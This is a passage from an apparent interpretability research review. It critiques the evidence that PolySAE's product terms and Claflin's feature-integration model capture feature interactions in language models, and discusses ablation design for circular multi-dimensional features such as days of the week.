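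*PolySAE* compares its autoencoder with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three rules for choosing the active features. For each of the 12 combinations of model and rule, it finds the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation, and trains a classifier on that feature's strength. The new autoencoder raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms, by about 8 percentage points. The gain was smaller in larger models, falling from nearly 12 points in GPT-2 Small to about 3 in Gemma-2-2B.

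*PolySAE* did not reconstruct better than an ordinary SAE. Its reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 combinations, lower in three and the same in two, and loss recovered never differed by more than 0.003. This is a little surprising, because *PolySAE* becomes an ordinary SAE when λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, so its best solution should be at least as good. Either the products add little that a linear decoder with this many features can't represent, or training doesn't find the best solution.

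The classification gain seems to come mostly from gathering a concept into one feature. In GPT-2 Small, with the simplest activation rule and a classifier that used one feature, the F1 score was 67.1 for the ordinary SAE and 77.9 for *PolySAE*. With five features, the scores were 82.3 and 84.7, so the gap shrank from 10.8 points to 2.4. The single-feature gain is still useful to someone who wants one feature per concept, and it might mean that *PolySAE* splits concepts less. But the gain may not all come from the products, because requiring the vectors to be perpendicular accounted for 2.9 points in a separate comparison. Training with the same constraint but without products would show how much the products contribute.

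The paper argues that the products reflect meaning more than frequency, partly because the interaction weights have a correlation of 0.06 with co-occurrence. In an ordinary SAE, by comparison, the covariance of two features' strengths has a correlation of 0.82 with how often they are active together. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because covariance measures how features vary together, while interaction weights are parameters of a decoder. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero, so we need other evidence to show that the products record composition.

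Some of that evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each of 70,000 feature pairs with non-negligible weights formed a sensible combined concept. It scored 12% of them above 0.9. We would need the percentage for random pairs to know whether 12% is high.

### Does the model use the products?

A product in the decoder describes how an activation is written, while an interaction, as defined earlier, depends on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so either can occur without the other.

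Suppose an activation contains z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₁z₂v, and the readout is three times the amount of v. Everything after this layer is linear. If both strengths are 1, the result of an ablation test depends on what it means to remove a feature:

- If we set a strength to zero in the *PolySAE* decoder, the product disappears too. The readout is 3 with both features and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 3.
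- If we subtract only z₁w₁ or z₂w₂ from the activation, v stays in place. The readout is 3 in all four runs, and there is no interaction.
- If an ordinary dictionary has a third feature for v, that feature accounts for the whole readout, and the effects of all three add up.

The threshold neuron is the reverse case. Its two features can appear in the activation as a plain sum, which leaves *PolySAE* no product to learn, and still interact in the next layer. The size of an interaction weight therefore doesn't show whether later layers combine two features. If anything, a product in the activation suggests that an *earlier* layer combined them. A researcher could check this by switching the two features on and off at the earlier layer and seeing whether v appears only when both are on.

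Better classification and reconstruction can't show that a model uses the products. The classifiers take the feature strengths as input and never run the rest of the model, and the reconstruction scores have the limits described earlier.

*PolySAE*'s steering experiment leaves out the product term. For each of 27 concepts, the researchers added the two linear directions, wᵢ + wⱼ, to activations in GPT-2 Small. In one example, adding "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". The target word rose in the model's ranking for 71% of 324 concept-prompt pairs, and *PolySAE*'s directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. Although the researchers drew the concepts from *PolySAE*'s own examples, these results are decent evidence that training with products gives better linear directions, but not that the products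 themselves affect the model. A more direct test of the products would add or remove λ₂zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ alone and compare the result with a random edit of the same length.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) comes closer to measuring how products of feature strengths contribute to the model's output. It takes the reconstruction from a 50,000-feature SAE at one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and adds a linear function of the feature strengths and a component built from their products. Training the SAE and both additions together lowered the reconstruction error by 41% compared with the SAE alone.

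When Claflin put the reconstructions into the model, the linear part alone reduced the excess KL divergence by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%. The nonlinear part does affect the model's output, but the linear part alone achieves almost all of the combined improvement. The linear part adds a fixed vector for each unit of a feature's strength, as an ordinary decoder does, so its gain is not evidence of interaction. Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. The overlap between the two parts matters more here, because only about one percentage point of the reduction requires products.

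Claflin also ran a two-by-two intervention experiment. A second SAE, trained on the nonlinear part, had a feature that responded differently to formal, casual, emotional and neutral text. Claflin fixed this feature at several strengths and measured the logits of four groups of words, such as "therefore" (formal and neutral) and "totally" (casual and emotional). The effect on formal and casual words depended on whether the words were emotional (p = 0.027). This is an interaction between two properties of the output words, caused by changing one feature. To show that the formality and emotion features interact, the experiment would have to switch both and measure their effect on a single output. The p-value is also not very strong evidence for one feature picked from 7,500, even though Claflin picked it for its activations and not for its effect on the logits.

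### Features with more than one dimension

A dictionary of single directions may also be a poor match for what a model represents. The best-known example is the circular representations mentioned earlier. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes how the days of the week and the months of the year lie around circles in the activations. The paper defines a multi-dimensional feature as one that can't be broken down into simpler features that are either independent or never present together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle meet neither condition, because each constrains the other and both are usually nonzero.

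Some evidence suggests that models use this circular structure. When researchers moved an activation to a different place on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" tended to change accordingly. The product terms in *PolySAE* still need to be tested with this kind of intervention.

How many interactions a researcher finds in such a task depends heavily on the dictionary. Suppose a model adds days by rotating the circle. If θ is the angle of the starting day and φ the angle to add, then

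cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

If the features are the coordinates, a researcher has four products to find. An SAE would more likely learn one feature for each of the seven days and one for each of the seven possible offsets. The researcher would then find 49 interacting day-offset pairs and might not notice that they all follow a single rule.

The coordinates also have a drawback, because switching one off moves the activation off the circle. A day at 45 degrees has coordinates (0.71, 0.71). Removing the second leaves (0.71, 0), which is 45 degrees away and too close to the centre. Neighbouring days are only 51 degrees apart, so this ablation nearly changes the day as well as weakening it. A better test would replace both coordinates at once with those of another day, and do the same for the offset.
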